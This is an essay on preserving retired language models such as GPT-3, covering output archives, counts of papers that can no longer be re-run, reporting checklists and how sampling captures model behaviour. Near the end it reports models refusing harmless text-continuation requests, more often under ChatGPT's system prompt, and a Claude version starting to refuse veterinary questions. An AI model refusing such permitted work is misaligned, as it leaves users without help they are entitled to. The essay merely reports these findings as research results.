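OpenAI published a file of GPT-3's writing with the original paper. According to the repository, the file contains unfiltered samples of 2,048 tokens each, or roughly 1,500 words. They are "unconditional", meaning that the model wrote them without a prompt. OpenAI set the temperature to 1 and limited the choice at each step to the most likely tokens that together made up 85% of the probability. A copy of the repository's front page from June 3, 2020 and a later index by Ecosyste.ms both list the file. It may no longer be available to download, so it would be safer for anyone who depends on it to keep a copy.

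These texts are valuable because nobody picked out the impressive ones. A historian could study which subjects GPT-3 wrote about without a prompt, how long it stayed on them and what offensive material it produced. Word counts should be treated with care, because the 85% limit removed the least likely choices and so probably made rare words rarer. The samples don't show how the model responded to requests. They come from the model in the paper, and OpenAI uploaded them on May 28, 2020, before it opened the API. It is reasonable to assume that davinci was the same model, but the repository does not mention that name.

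A much larger record comes from HELM, the Stanford project that Liang and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper. They ran 30 models through the same tests and released all the prompts and replies. For davinci they recorded 606,253 queries and about 422 million tokens. In *Downloading Raw Results*, CRFM, the Stanford centre behind HELM, explains how to download the data without an account. The original project's results, which cover many models, take up more than five terabytes.

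Most of the 422 million tokens were probably in the prompts, not in GPT-3's own writing. Each query averaged about 700 tokens, and its prompt typically included five worked examples. In a sample question about anatomy, the model could answer with only one token, the letter of one of four choices. A truthfulness test allowed five tokens, and a news summarisation task allowed 128. In some tests the model wrote nothing and only returned probabilities for existing text.

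HELM is therefore a good source on how GPT-3 performed on tests. A historian could examine GPT-3's mistakes question by question, see how its answers changed with different worked examples, and compare it with 29 other models on the same prompts. Liang and colleagues also collected some freer writing. They had the models continue the openings of Wikipedia articles and web pages, and write headlines and divisive social media posts to test their potential for disinformation.

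It is harder to learn from HELM how varied GPT-3's writing was, because most of the tests used temperature 0, which suppresses variety. When Liang and colleagues tested whether the models would reproduce passages from books, they could afford only one continuation per prompt, and they warned that the test might therefore miss some copying. The data also cannot show how ordinary customers used the model or how it behaved over a long exchange. But HELM did record the time of each query, which helps later readers establish what was running.

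Other outputs are scattered through research papers, blogs and forums. Milička and colleagues note that many informal collections have appeared since GPT-3's release, but without a systematic method of gathering or preserving them. People often shared such examples because they found them clever, funny or alarming. In *PLEASE don't remove davinci-003 it performs better as any chatGPT model*, a forum thread from before the shutdown, one user gave the same opening about a dragon over Paris to text-davinci-003 and its replacement, and called the results "a nice memorial". A historian could use the thread as evidence of how people felt about the shutdown, but it is nearly useless for studying the base model, because text-davinci-003 was an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 model.

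### Documentation disappears too

The names are hard to sort out partly because OpenAI has removed its "Model index for researchers", which stated which models belonged to which series. Before OpenAI published that page, outsiders had no clear way of knowing that text-davinci-002 was part of GPT-3.5, so a researcher could have reported its results in good faith as results from GPT-3. A web archive still has a copy of the page. A user's note on Scrapbox, *GPT-3.5*, preserves the page's old address and the statement that OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series "on a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021".

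Smaller details were lost too. The July 2023 announcement includes davinci-instruct-beta, the first version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, but OpenAI's current list of shutdowns omits it. Someone who found the name in an old paper and checked only that list might think the paper had the name wrong.

### Is the model "probably lost forever"?

Milička and colleagues are right that the public has lost access to the original GPT-3, and no company has announced a plan to restore it. But there is no public evidence that anyone has destroyed the weights. In its shutdown notices, OpenAI told customers that they would no longer be able to reach the models, but it did not mention deleting the weights or promise to keep them.

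OpenAI presumably had the weights until at least January 2024, since it was still running the model. It would have had little need to delete them to save space, because the model's 350 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary external drive. But it could still have lost them through neglect or deleted them under a security policy. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI would keep GPT-4's weights for future historians, but he made no such promise about GPT-3.

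Microsoft may have a copy too. In September 2020 it announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which allowed it to use the technology in its own products while OpenAI continued to sell access through the API. The two companies have not published the full terms, so outsiders do not know whether Microsoft received permanent copies of the weights or had to delete them at some point. The *davinci-002* entry in Microsoft's model catalogue refers to "the deprecated Curie and Davinci models", which suggests that Microsoft had offered them to its customers, but not that it still has them.

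The original GPT-3 is lost to the public, but it may not be lost forever, because the fate of its weights is unknown. If the weights were destroyed, researchers can study only the model's old outputs. If OpenAI or Microsoft still has them, either company might one day run the model for researchers, provided their agreements allow it and someone can make the software work.

### Can another model take its place?

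OpenAI's own substitute was davinci-002, also a base model. Milička and colleagues considered it to have all the characteristics of the original GPT-3, which is fair as a description of the type of model. But OpenAI's *davinci-002* presents it as a replacement for both davinci and curie, a much smaller GPT-3 model, and Microsoft calls it "a smaller, faster model". Its price of $2 per million tokens, a tenth of davinci's final price, fits Microsoft's description but does not prove that the model was smaller.

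In the forum thread about text-davinci-003, the user who posted the dragon stories wrote that the original GPT-3 could "complete beautifully" and that davinci-002 could not even match the examples OpenAI had published for GPT-2 in 2019. This is one person's judgement. Like the original GPT-3, davinci-002 is now unavailable.

Open-weight models are a more lasting alternative. Meta introduced OPT-175B in 2022 as a model of roughly the same size and performance as GPT-3. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from the BigScience research collaboration, followed that year. Both are suitable for many questions about large base models of that period, but less so for questions about GPT-3 itself.

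The number of weights describes a model's size but not what it has learned. Developers start with random weights and adjust them step by step to fit the training text, so the final weights depend on that text and can also vary with the random start. Liang and colleagues found that larger models did reliably better than smaller ones in the same family, but that size was a poor guide to performance across families. BLOOM also uses a different tokenizer from davinci, so the two models' probabilities for individual tokens are not directly comparable.

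The models did differ on whole passages, which allow a fairer comparison. Liang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted three collections of English text. OPT-175B and BLOOM were consistently among the five best, but davinci was not. Some of the models had trained on one of the collections, which may have given them an advantage. Such differences in training would also make a substitute write differently from GPT-3, because a model's training text affects which words it is likely to choose.

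Similar test scores would not show that two models behave alike, either. Two models that each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly might get the same 70 right, or they might share only 40 correct answers, with just one of them right on each of the other 60 questions. Scores also depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when Liang and colleagues presented each ending separately and 30.2% when they listed the endings together, as in an exam. On a set of yes-or-no questions, davinci's score ranged from 67.9% to 77.0% depending on which worked examples came first. Two models with equal scores under one arrangement could score very differently under another, and neither score would measure how they write a story.

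HELM's archive contains the replies of davinci, OPT-175B and BLOOM to the same questions. A researcher can count how often an open model chose the same answer as davinci, including the same wrong one, before using it in place of GPT-3 for a similar task. There is much less of GPT-3's writing available for comparing stories, letters or long conversations.

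## How much published research can no longer be re-run, and does it matter?

About a third of the language-processing papers that used closed models relied on at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. The share is now much higher because OpenAI retired the standard versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in October. When researchers tried to repeat software engineering experiments, missing code and data stopped them more often than retired models did. Whether this matters depends on what a paper claims, since some results can be checked without any model while others require the original.

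### Counting language-processing papers

Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers from 2018 to 2026 in the ACL Anthology, an open archive of research on language processing. They took the archive as it stood on June 24, 2026, removed the bibliographies and gave the text of each paper to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. They told it to list every model the authors had run themselves, leave out models the authors only cited, and copy a short passage containing each name as evidence.

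They manually compared all 425 models extracted from a sample of 100 papers with the original PDFs and found an average accuracy of 94.6%. They also repeated the whole extraction with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, which agreed with Gemma 96.7% of the time. The manual check covered only models that Gemma had listed, so it doesn't estimate how many Gemma missed. Any missed models would make the counts too low.

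In all, 20,575 papers used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or 27.8% of the collection and 47.8% of the papers since 2023. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of those 20,575 papers. Dong and colleagues then looked up the models on the providers' retirement lists.

| Status on June 24, 2026 | Papers | Share of the 20,575 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model deprecated (including those shut down) | 14,723 | 71.6% |
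| At least one model shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every closed model from the three companies shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

If a paper compared five models and four still run, most of its work may still be repeatable. The 1,348 papers in the last row can no longer be re-run on any of the closed models they used from these companies, though some may also have used open-weight models. Open-weight models are slightly more common in the archive, with 22,883 papers using at least one.

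Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. Most authors wrote just a name like "GPT-4". For these names, Dong and colleagues used the model family's retirement dates, because providers typically discontinue a whole family at once. But OpenAI shut down the first two GPT-4 snapshots seven months apart, so a reader often cannot tell which date applies when an author wrote only "GPT-4".

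Dong and colleagues could not match more than a quarter of the mentions to any dated release, often because the papers gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT". They therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

### What has happened since June?

The count dates from before the October shutdowns. Every model version that Dong and colleagues list as deprecated but still running had a shutdown date of December 11, 2026 or earlier. If the providers keep to those dates, at least one model used in each of the 14,723 papers with a deprecated model will be unavailable by then, and the share of closed-model papers with a missing model will have risen from 34.3% to 71.6% in less than six months.

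Much of this rise has already happened, because the archive has 6,513 papers that used "GPT-4" and 3,513 that used "GPT-3.5-turbo".

The share will probably rise again when OpenAI finishes shutting down GPT-4o in January 2027. Almost as many papers used GPT-4o as GPT-4, and when Dong and colleagues made their count, OpenAI had not yet set a shutdown date for the last two GPT-4o snapshots.

### Biomedical papers

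Medical researchers face the same problem, and some of their papers appear after the model they used has been retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, for original research since 2022 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They used GPT-4o to extract the model names from abstracts. Two people checked 50 of the papers and found an average accuracy of 96.2%. Most of the errors were models that GPT-4o had missed.

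The analysis excluded names without a version, such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and kept the 50 most common models. This left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper. Commercial models with a traceable version made up 77.7% of the mentions.

For 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date came before publication or within two years after it. In 256 cases (2.9%), the model was retired before the paper came out. The authors presumably ran their experiments while the model was available and then waited for peer review, but readers of the published paper could never repeat them through the ordinary service. This happened to 57 of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32 of the 63 that used GPT-3.

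The result depends on the choice of a two-year limit and on which retirement dates the companies have announced. Wolfrath and colleagues had no date for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so they did not count any of the 1,426 mentions of those models as at risk. OpenAI has since announced the January shutdown, so every such paper published after mid-January 2025 now falls within the limit. If all 1,426 mentions qualified, the overall share at risk would be about 58%, but the true figure is somewhat lower because some of the papers came out in 2024.

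The paper's abstract and main text differ on several details. The abstract gives March 2026 as the end of the search and 61,077 as the number of abstracts, while the main text gives July 2026 and 65,955. March is more likely to be right for the final data, because the yearly counts add up to 8,931 with only the first quarter of 2026 included. The abstract also reports a median of 538 days from publication to retirement and the main text a mean of 546, which could both be correct. None of these differences affects the 41.6%, which follows from the counts in the main text.

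Wolfrath and colleagues will soon have the same problem, because they used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will remove from its own API in January. They accessed it through Microsoft's Azure service, where the date may differ. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using open-weight models for their extraction.

### What happens when someone tries to repeat the experiments?

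Both counts show which models have been retired, but other problems can also prevent a study from being repeated. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to re-run studies from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences.

The sample has 78 suitable papers from one conference, ICSE, and seven from another, ASE. The ASE papers had all earned a badge for sharing their materials, so the sample slightly favours well-documented work.

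| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Seemed to provide complete code and data | 18 |
| Were complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Dong and colleagues say Angermeir and colleagues found that none of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models was fully reproducible. That overstates the result, because only 69 of the studies used OpenAI's models and Angermeir's team could run only five.

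Most of the losses were unrelated to retired models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Eight referred to the model only by a general term such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT".

Among the 18 papers that looked promising, Angermeir and colleagues most often found missing files and problems with the versions of supporting software, each affecting six papers. They list five papers with retired models, although their text says "at least four". They could still partly run two of those five. Of the other three, two also had faults in their code, and one also relied on another online service that had changed. So retirement was not the only recorded obstacle for any of the 13 papers that failed at this stage.

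Model retirement limited what Angermeir and colleagues could test in the studies they were able to run. One study had used code-davinci-002 for most of its experiments, so they could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another had used text-davinci-003 as one of its four models.

They ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500. They calculated a range covering the middle 95% of their results, using a statistical method that randomly reweights the runs 10,000 times and averages the outcomes. They considered a published number likely to be reproducible if it fell inside that range.

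By this test, a study of translating computer code failed clearly. It had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but the range in the new runs was 45.6% to 55.3%. A study of automatic log analysis did much better, with 25 of 32 published numbers inside the range of the new runs. Some of the other seven missed only narrowly. For example, one published score was 0.857, and the lowest new score was 0.862.

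The test can also be too easy to pass. In a study on detecting security flaws, the precision of one set-up (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% across runs. Almost any plausible published number would have fallen within that range, so a match is weak evidence that the original result was right. Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about this case too.

The large failures are difficult to interpret because the models may have differed. The translation study did not specify which GPT-4 snapshot it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613. For three of the other studies they used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, although one paper had specified the June 2023 version. The lower scores could come from the different snapshot, the rebuilt software or a problem in the original work. Nobody can now investigate this through OpenAI's ordinary API, because OpenAI shut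 down both substitute models in October. As a result, four of the five repetitions can no longer be repeated either.

Keeping GPT-4 running would not have helped with most of these papers, because there was no working code to run on it. For the experiments on code-davinci-002, sharing the code would not have been enough, because re-running them also requires the model. Better research habits would help with missing code, and longer-lived models would help with missing models, a problem that is growing as more models retire.

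### Which claims need the original model?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that the answer depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. They compare closed and open-weight models for six kinds of conclusion:

| Conclusion | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A system did something at least once | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Here is a solution that others can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
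| This model performs at a certain level | Only if the version is stable and identified | Sufficient |
| One model performs better than another | Also requires separating the model from the service around it | Sufficient |
| A model's outputs reveal why it behaves as it does | Also requires information such as probabilities | Sufficient |
| A particular process inside the model causes its behaviour | Not sufficient | Sometimes sufficient |

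The first two kinds still hold after a shutdown. If a model finds a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check the proof without knowing which model wrote it. If a chatbot once gave dangerous medical advice, that remains true after the company retires it. Michaelov and colleagues call the second example an existence proof, a demonstration that something is possible. It does depend on a reliable record, because if the researcher did not save the reply, other people have to take their word for it.

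Evaluation is different because readers usually want to know more than how a model did in a single test. A claim that a model answers 80% of medical questions correctly implies that it would do about as well on similar questions later. Testing that claim requires putting new questions to the same model. Testing a comparison requires both models to remain available and identifiable.

A comparison of two closed models has another weakness, even while both are running, because the services around them may differ. If neither product changes, a researcher can still report which did better, but cannot say that the difference comes from the language models themselves.

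Retirement matters least for claims about processes inside a model, because an API never gave researchers access to those processes. Even with open weights, researchers may need the training data or copies of the model from earlier in its training to show that a particular set of training texts caused a behaviour.

When a model is retired, researchers can no longer check earlier findings with a fresh run or extend them with new questions. But a well-documented test of GPT-4 from June 2023 is still evidence about GPT-4 in June 2023. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a retired model "expires" with it, which is too strong if it means that the findings stop being true or useful. Dong and colleagues are more careful. They use "reproducibility" only for running the original experiment again, and do not judge whether the published conclusions are right.

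### Should a good finding hold on other models?

Some researchers may see little reason to keep an old model just to re-run old experiments. If a finding about language models matters, it should appear in other models too, and if it appears only in one discontinued product, it was perhaps never very interesting. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose definitions Angermeir and colleagues adopt, says that another group *reproduces* a computational result when it obtains the result with the original authors' materials, and *replicates* it when it uses materials it has developed independently. Researchers who see little reason to keep old models could argue that science needs replication, which a shutdown does not prevent.

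This is a good argument for many studies of methods. One of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues re-ran had proposed adding information to prompts to help a model write better summaries of code. In the new runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the simpler alternative with Python and PHP. Running the old snapshot again could show whether the original scores were accurate, but a programmer choosing a method today would care more about the new results.

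Researchers also move on from old models quickly, whether or not the models still run. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in scientific papers up to the end of 2025. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after a year and a half.

Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time for which its yearly use stays above half its peak, and estimates that this shrinks by 23% with each later release year. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half its lifespan. The year of release predicted lifespan better than whether a model was open, which suggests that researchers abandon even models they could still download. (The newest models have had less time to show a late revival, but the result held when Trišović required a minimum age.)

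These figures measure how often researchers choose a model for new work, not how long other people rely on the results. A doctor may read a 2024 evaluation of GPT-4 in 2027, when few researchers would start a new study with that model.

The argument for replication fails when the model itself is the object of study. Suppose an employer used GPT-4 to rank job applicants in 2024, and a rejected applicant suspects that it was biased. Testing a 2026 model would not show whether GPT-4 was biased. Michaelov and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of closed models in research, agree that studies of AI's effects on society should generally examine the systems that the public uses. Historians also need access to the systems that people used, and the COVID-19 study depended on GPT-3 in particular.

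A failed replication is also ambiguous, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out about Codex. After 15 new runs of the code translation study, nobody knows whether the original 79.9% was wrong or GPT-4 had changed. If the original snapshot were known and still available, rerunning the study on it could show which.

Even a successful replication may be weak evidence that a finding holds for language models in general. Of the closed-model papers in the ACL Anthology, 95% used OpenAI's models, so many findings about "language models" are largely findings about one company's products. If a result from GPT-4 appears again in GPT-4o, the cause could be something OpenAI does in training both. Testing models from several developers would be more convincing.

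Angermeir and colleagues also rejected the idea that old results can serve as a minimum that newer models should beat, because several scores from their runs of the code translation and code summary studies were well below the published ones.

The case for keeping old models is weak for general claims about how to write prompts, which researchers can test on current models, but strong for claims about how a particular system affected its users. Many papers fall between these cases because their authors tested one or two closed models and then drew conclusions about language models in general. For such studies, also testing an open-weight model is a sensible precaution. It shows whether the finding is specific to one product and leaves later researchers with a model they can run.

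### What should authors report?

With better reporting, readers can learn which retired model a study used and what they can still check, though they still can't run the model. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require papers to state the exact model version, just as clinical researchers have to report drug lot numbers. For work that must stay repeatable for a long time, such as support for clinical guidelines, they also recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper.

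Dong and colleagues propose a longer checklist. Its general part covers the model's exact name, its role in the study, the date of use, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. Four more items cover models that run on someone else's servers.

The best-known alternative is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues developed it by consulting experts in two rounds (*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, 2026). In the first, 68 experts rated 29 possible items. The organisers then merged and revised these, and 80 experts voted on which to keep. Fourteen items received the required share of more than two thirds of the votes, and several of the others became optional items in the online version.

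| Dong and colleagues' item for hosted models | Closest match in GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|
| Platform and interface, including any memory, web search or tools | Required items on access, customisation and memory |
| Whether the model still runs, and its scheduled retirement date | Optional question on whether access could end |
| Plan for after retirement | Optional items on transcripts and on comparison with other models |
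| Number of calls, tokens and cost | Optional item on computing resources |

Dong and colleagues state that GUIDE-LLM has no counterpart to their items on retirement. This is true of the scheduled date but slightly overstated for the plan. Version 1.1 of the *GUIDE-LLM* template has a required item on shared code, and according to its explanation, authors should indicate whether they have shared logs or transcripts. An author who follows it carefully could publish the same outputs. However, no item directly addresses what readers should do once the model is retired.

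Even when a paper gives the exact model version and date of use, which GUIDE-LLM does require, readers may not be able to look up the retirement date later, because providers do not always keep old dates online. Google has removed the retirement dates for PaLM 2 and the first Gemini models from its current pages, so Dong and colleagues had to rely on older documentation. Recording the retirement date in the paper takes one line and avoids this problem.

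The checklists have limits that their creators mostly acknowledge. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that reporting the settings does not guarantee that others will get the same results.

Angermeir and colleagues found that about half the papers whose materials had earned an official badge for being reusable no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

Researchers also disagree about how strictly reviewers should apply such lists. Michaelov and colleagues' own checklist asks whether others can use an identical and stable version of the system. Authors who used an API will generally have to answer no and justify their choice. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that draws broader conclusions from closed models than the evidence allows. Dong and colleagues want reviewers to treat their items as information to report, not as grounds for rejection. They worry in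 particular that the question about cost could be used against researchers with little money.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Researchers can usually add a missing version number easily before publication, but they may need new experiments to support a conclusion about all language models drawn from one unnamed version of ChatGPT.

Dong and colleagues give authors three options for the period after a model is retired: publishing the raw outputs, naming an open-weight substitute and reporting its results, or stating that exact repetition will be impossible. Only the raw outputs preserve evidence of how the original model behaved, and for many studies they are small. In their invented example, a researcher sends 45,000 short political posts to GPT-4o for about $11 and gets back roughly ten tokens for each. The replies would total about two megabytes of text.

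## What does sampling a model while it runs preserve?

What later readers can learn from a sample archive depends on which prompts the collector chose, how often they repeated each one and how much of each response they saved. AI Brown and AI Koditex, the two collections by Milička and colleagues, are a good case because they followed a careful plan, and because OpenAI and Anthropic have since shut down most of the models they had in these collections.

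### The design of AI Brown and AI Koditex

AI Brown starts from BE21, a collection of 500 British texts in many genres compiled by the linguist Paul Baker. The texts date from before ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote them. AI Koditex starts from Koditex, a similar Czech collection. Milička and colleagues took 676 written texts from it, leaving out translations and using no more than one sample from each source.

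The researchers prompted the models with the first 500 words of each text and kept the rest (about 1,500 words in English) to compare with what the models wrote.

Texts to continue make better prompts for this purpose than questions. The opening of a news report and the opening of a novel lead a model towards different vocabulary and sentences, but an assistant tends to answer questions in its usual helpful tone, so 500 questions might produce 500 samples of much the same style. Continuing a text also suits base models. Milička and colleagues point out that companies often train on the questions in popular benchmarks, which makes the answers unrepresentative. The researchers could not make the prompts much longer, because davinci-002 could handle only 2,049 tokens of prompt and reply together, and 500 English words take up about 670 tokens.

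The paper counts 13 models but describes 16 versions, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Most ran at temperatures 0 and 1, but the published texts from davinci-002 and the base version of Llama 3.1 are at temperature 1 only. GPT-3.5 Turbo also ran at 0.5, and once more with a leaked copy of ChatGPT's system prompt. The instruction-tuned models were normally asked for at least 5,000 words, but limits of 1,400 or 4,096 tokens stopped them well short of that.

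Milička and colleagues' collection has 32 sets of English texts, with 27 million words and punctuation marks, and 28 Czech sets, with 21.5 million. They used the same seed for all requests to OpenAI and published their scripts so that others can make similar collections. The raw version includes refusals and remarks such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation", which the cleaned version leaves out. A folder named "Failed" holds outputs that were too poor to include. Everything is in LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ, a repository for language data that gives each collection a permanent identifier, so a citation will still work if the web address changes.

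Researchers can use the raw responses to answer questions that the paper leaves open. For instance, the Czech texts from GPT-4o total 965,428 words at temperature 0 and 557,861 at temperature 1. Temperature may not explain the difference, because Milička and colleagues generated the temperature 1 texts in July 2024 and the temperature 0 texts in May 2025, and they identify the model only by the alias gpt-4o. OpenAI released two newer snapshots between those dates. Its API normally returns the name of the model that answered, so the saved responses should show whether both sets came from the same one.

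### What the texts already show

The phrase "testament to", which many ChatGPT users will recognise, appears 222 times per million words in AI Brown and 7 times per million in BE21. The human rate is imprecise because BE21 has about a million words and so contains only around seven uses, whereas the AI rate is based on about 6,000. The longer phrase "a testament to the" appears 163 times per million in AI Brown and never in BE21.

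The phrase comes mainly from instruction-tuned models, including those of different companies, and is rare or absent in the base models. Milička and colleagues suggest that companies train their assistants partly on text from other models, which could spread such phrases between models. The archive is consistent with this explanation but does not test it. Most of the instruction-tuned models also received an instruction that the base models did not, which may explain part of the difference.

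Repeated phrases were even more common in Czech. The most frequent four-word sequence appeared about 15 times per million words in the human texts, compared with 346 in AI Koditex. Much of the difference came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which sometimes got stuck in loops. In one text, Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated the Czech word for "against" so often that "against against against against" became one of the ten most common sequences in the collection. A researcher who counted words without reading the texts could mistake an error in one text for a general pattern.

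Refusals show how much the service around a model can matter. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received a simple request to continue the text, it refused at most 0.4% of the English texts and 1.3% of the Czech ones. With ChatGPT's system prompt, it refused 7.0% and 7.1%, often with a creative excuse. (The figures also depend on where the request to continue stood. When the researchers put it before the text, the model refused often and wrote only about half as much as they intended.)

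The weakest outputs may interest historians most. At temperature 1, davinci-002's Czech was often incoherent and ungrammatical. Milička and colleagues compare it to nonsense poetry, but included it as a historical artefact. Keeping only good writing would have lost this evidence of how poorly a well-known model handled a language with about ten million speakers. Llama 3.1's Czech was also unusable, and some of it survives in the "Failed" folder.

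Other researchers can use the same texts to study questions the collectors did not have in mind. Milička and colleagues have already compared vocabulary and found it at least as varied at temperature 1 as at temperature 0 in every case except DeepSeek's Czech. In a related study, they found that base models generally matched the style of each genre better than instruction-tuned models did.

### How many replies are enough?

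Suppose a model does something unusual, such as switching to another language, in one reply out of a thousand. If replies are independent and each has a probability *p* of showing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.001 and 500 replies, this is 39%, so one of the English sets in AI Brown would be more likely to miss the behaviour than to include it.

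| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 500 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 29,956 |

The formula also limits what a researcher can conclude when a behaviour never appears. If its true rate were 0.6%, a set of 500 replies would contain no example only about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives nearly the same answer.)

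This bound applies only to prompts of the same kind. A researcher who finds no dangerous instructions in 500 continuations of ordinary British prose has learned very little about how the model would respond to a request for such instructions. Collecting more replies to the same prompts would not help much. If a model always fails on one unusual prompt in a thousand and the collection doesn't include such a prompt, a hundred replies to each collected prompt will not reveal the problem.

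### Why one reply per prompt is not enough

Suppose one model answers each of 500 yes-or-no questions at random, with equal probability, while another always answers yes to the same 250 and no to the rest. An archive with one reply per question would contain about 250 yeses from each model, and a reader could not tell which one was answering at random. Two replies per question would make the difference obvious, because only the first model's replies would differ from each other, on about half the questions.

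In AI Brown, most models continued each text twice, but at different temperatures, so the two continuations do not show how much a model's output varied at either temperature. Where the API returned log-probabilities, they help a little, because they show which other words the model might have produced at each point, but they do not show what text would have followed those words.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models 96 very short questions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each at a requested temperature of 1, and all the transcripts are public. The models' answers were very similar. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, and when the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Repeating the questions showed that Claude Fable 5's unusual preference for gouda was stable, since it named that cheese all eight times. Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers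 overall, but much of this was due to random sampling, and its answers became more conventional at temperature 0.

The census is good for comparing many models and measuring how much each one varies, but you can learn almost nothing from one-word answers about how a model writes. Parikh began with 31 prompts and added 65 more after some models had left the catalogue, so three of the 105 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, have answers only to the original 31.

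### Conversations, tools and hidden reasoning

If nobody sent a particular prompt while a model was running, its replies to similar prompts can be a poor guide to how it would have answered. When Parikh asked the models to name a painter in one word, 59% of the answers were Picasso. Without the one-word limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh.

Long conversations are harder to sample because each message depends on the ones before it. If a user could plausibly send any of ten messages at each turn, five turns would allow 100,000 different conversations. A collector can save a few of them but cannot show what would have happened if the user had objected at the third turn. When a model searches the web or edits files, its actions also depend on what it finds, and someone reading the record later cannot change a web page to see what the model would have done instead.

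Sampling preserves only what the provider returns, which may include just a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning of two gpt-oss models, although OpenAI has published the weights of both. Saved text also leaves out a model's internal states, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and choosing a token. Researchers may be able to study those later if the provider keeps the weights.

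Other collections cover conversations better than AI Brown does. Infinite Backrooms, one of the informal collections that Milička and colleagues mention, is a website that shows how AI models behave when they talk to each other at length with little human guidance, which AI Brown does not show. But the website was not compiled systematically, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often models behave that way.

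LMSYS-Chat-1M contains about a million conversations between real users and several language models. It is a much better source than a fixed-prompt collection like AI Brown on what people wanted from chatbots and how they phrased their requests. It is less suitable for comparing models, because users chose their own prompts and usually did not ask every model the same question.

### Sampling the same model again

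A collector can also send the same prompts to one model on different dates. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) did this with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated snapshot that OpenAI presents as fixed. The model played an investor and decided how much money to give a start-up. The business stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran each of the 216 combinations 25 times, or 5,400 requests on each date.

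The table shows how strongly some of the founder's characteristics affected the amount. The numbers are differences between group averages, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Characteristic | September 14, 2025 | September 14, 2026 | October 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
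| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The overall pattern of nine such effects changed over the year by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). But when Facchini allowed for differences between individual founder names and for the number of comparisons, none of the nine changes was statistically significant by itself. The third set of requests shows that the effect of an elite university hardly moved in five weeks, after falling noticeably in a year.

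The prompt files saved from both years are identical, so Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts. But the 2025 program did not record the model name returned with each response, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage records no longer went back far enough to confirm it. Facchini therefore reports that the answers under this name changed, but does not claim to know whether OpenAI changed the service, replaced the model or did something else.

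Even a one-day gap between samples can matter. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The news may have increased the differences, but a collector who samples a model on a single afternoon could still underestimate how much its answers vary.

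A change can also affect some behaviours and leave others alone. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, seven weeks apart. One measure of how the order of the options influenced the model's answers fell by about half, while a measure of its response to reversed wording stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began to refuse two questions about veterinary care that it had previously answered. The study therefore treats the date as part of what it measured. Repeating only the reversed-wording test would have shown no change.

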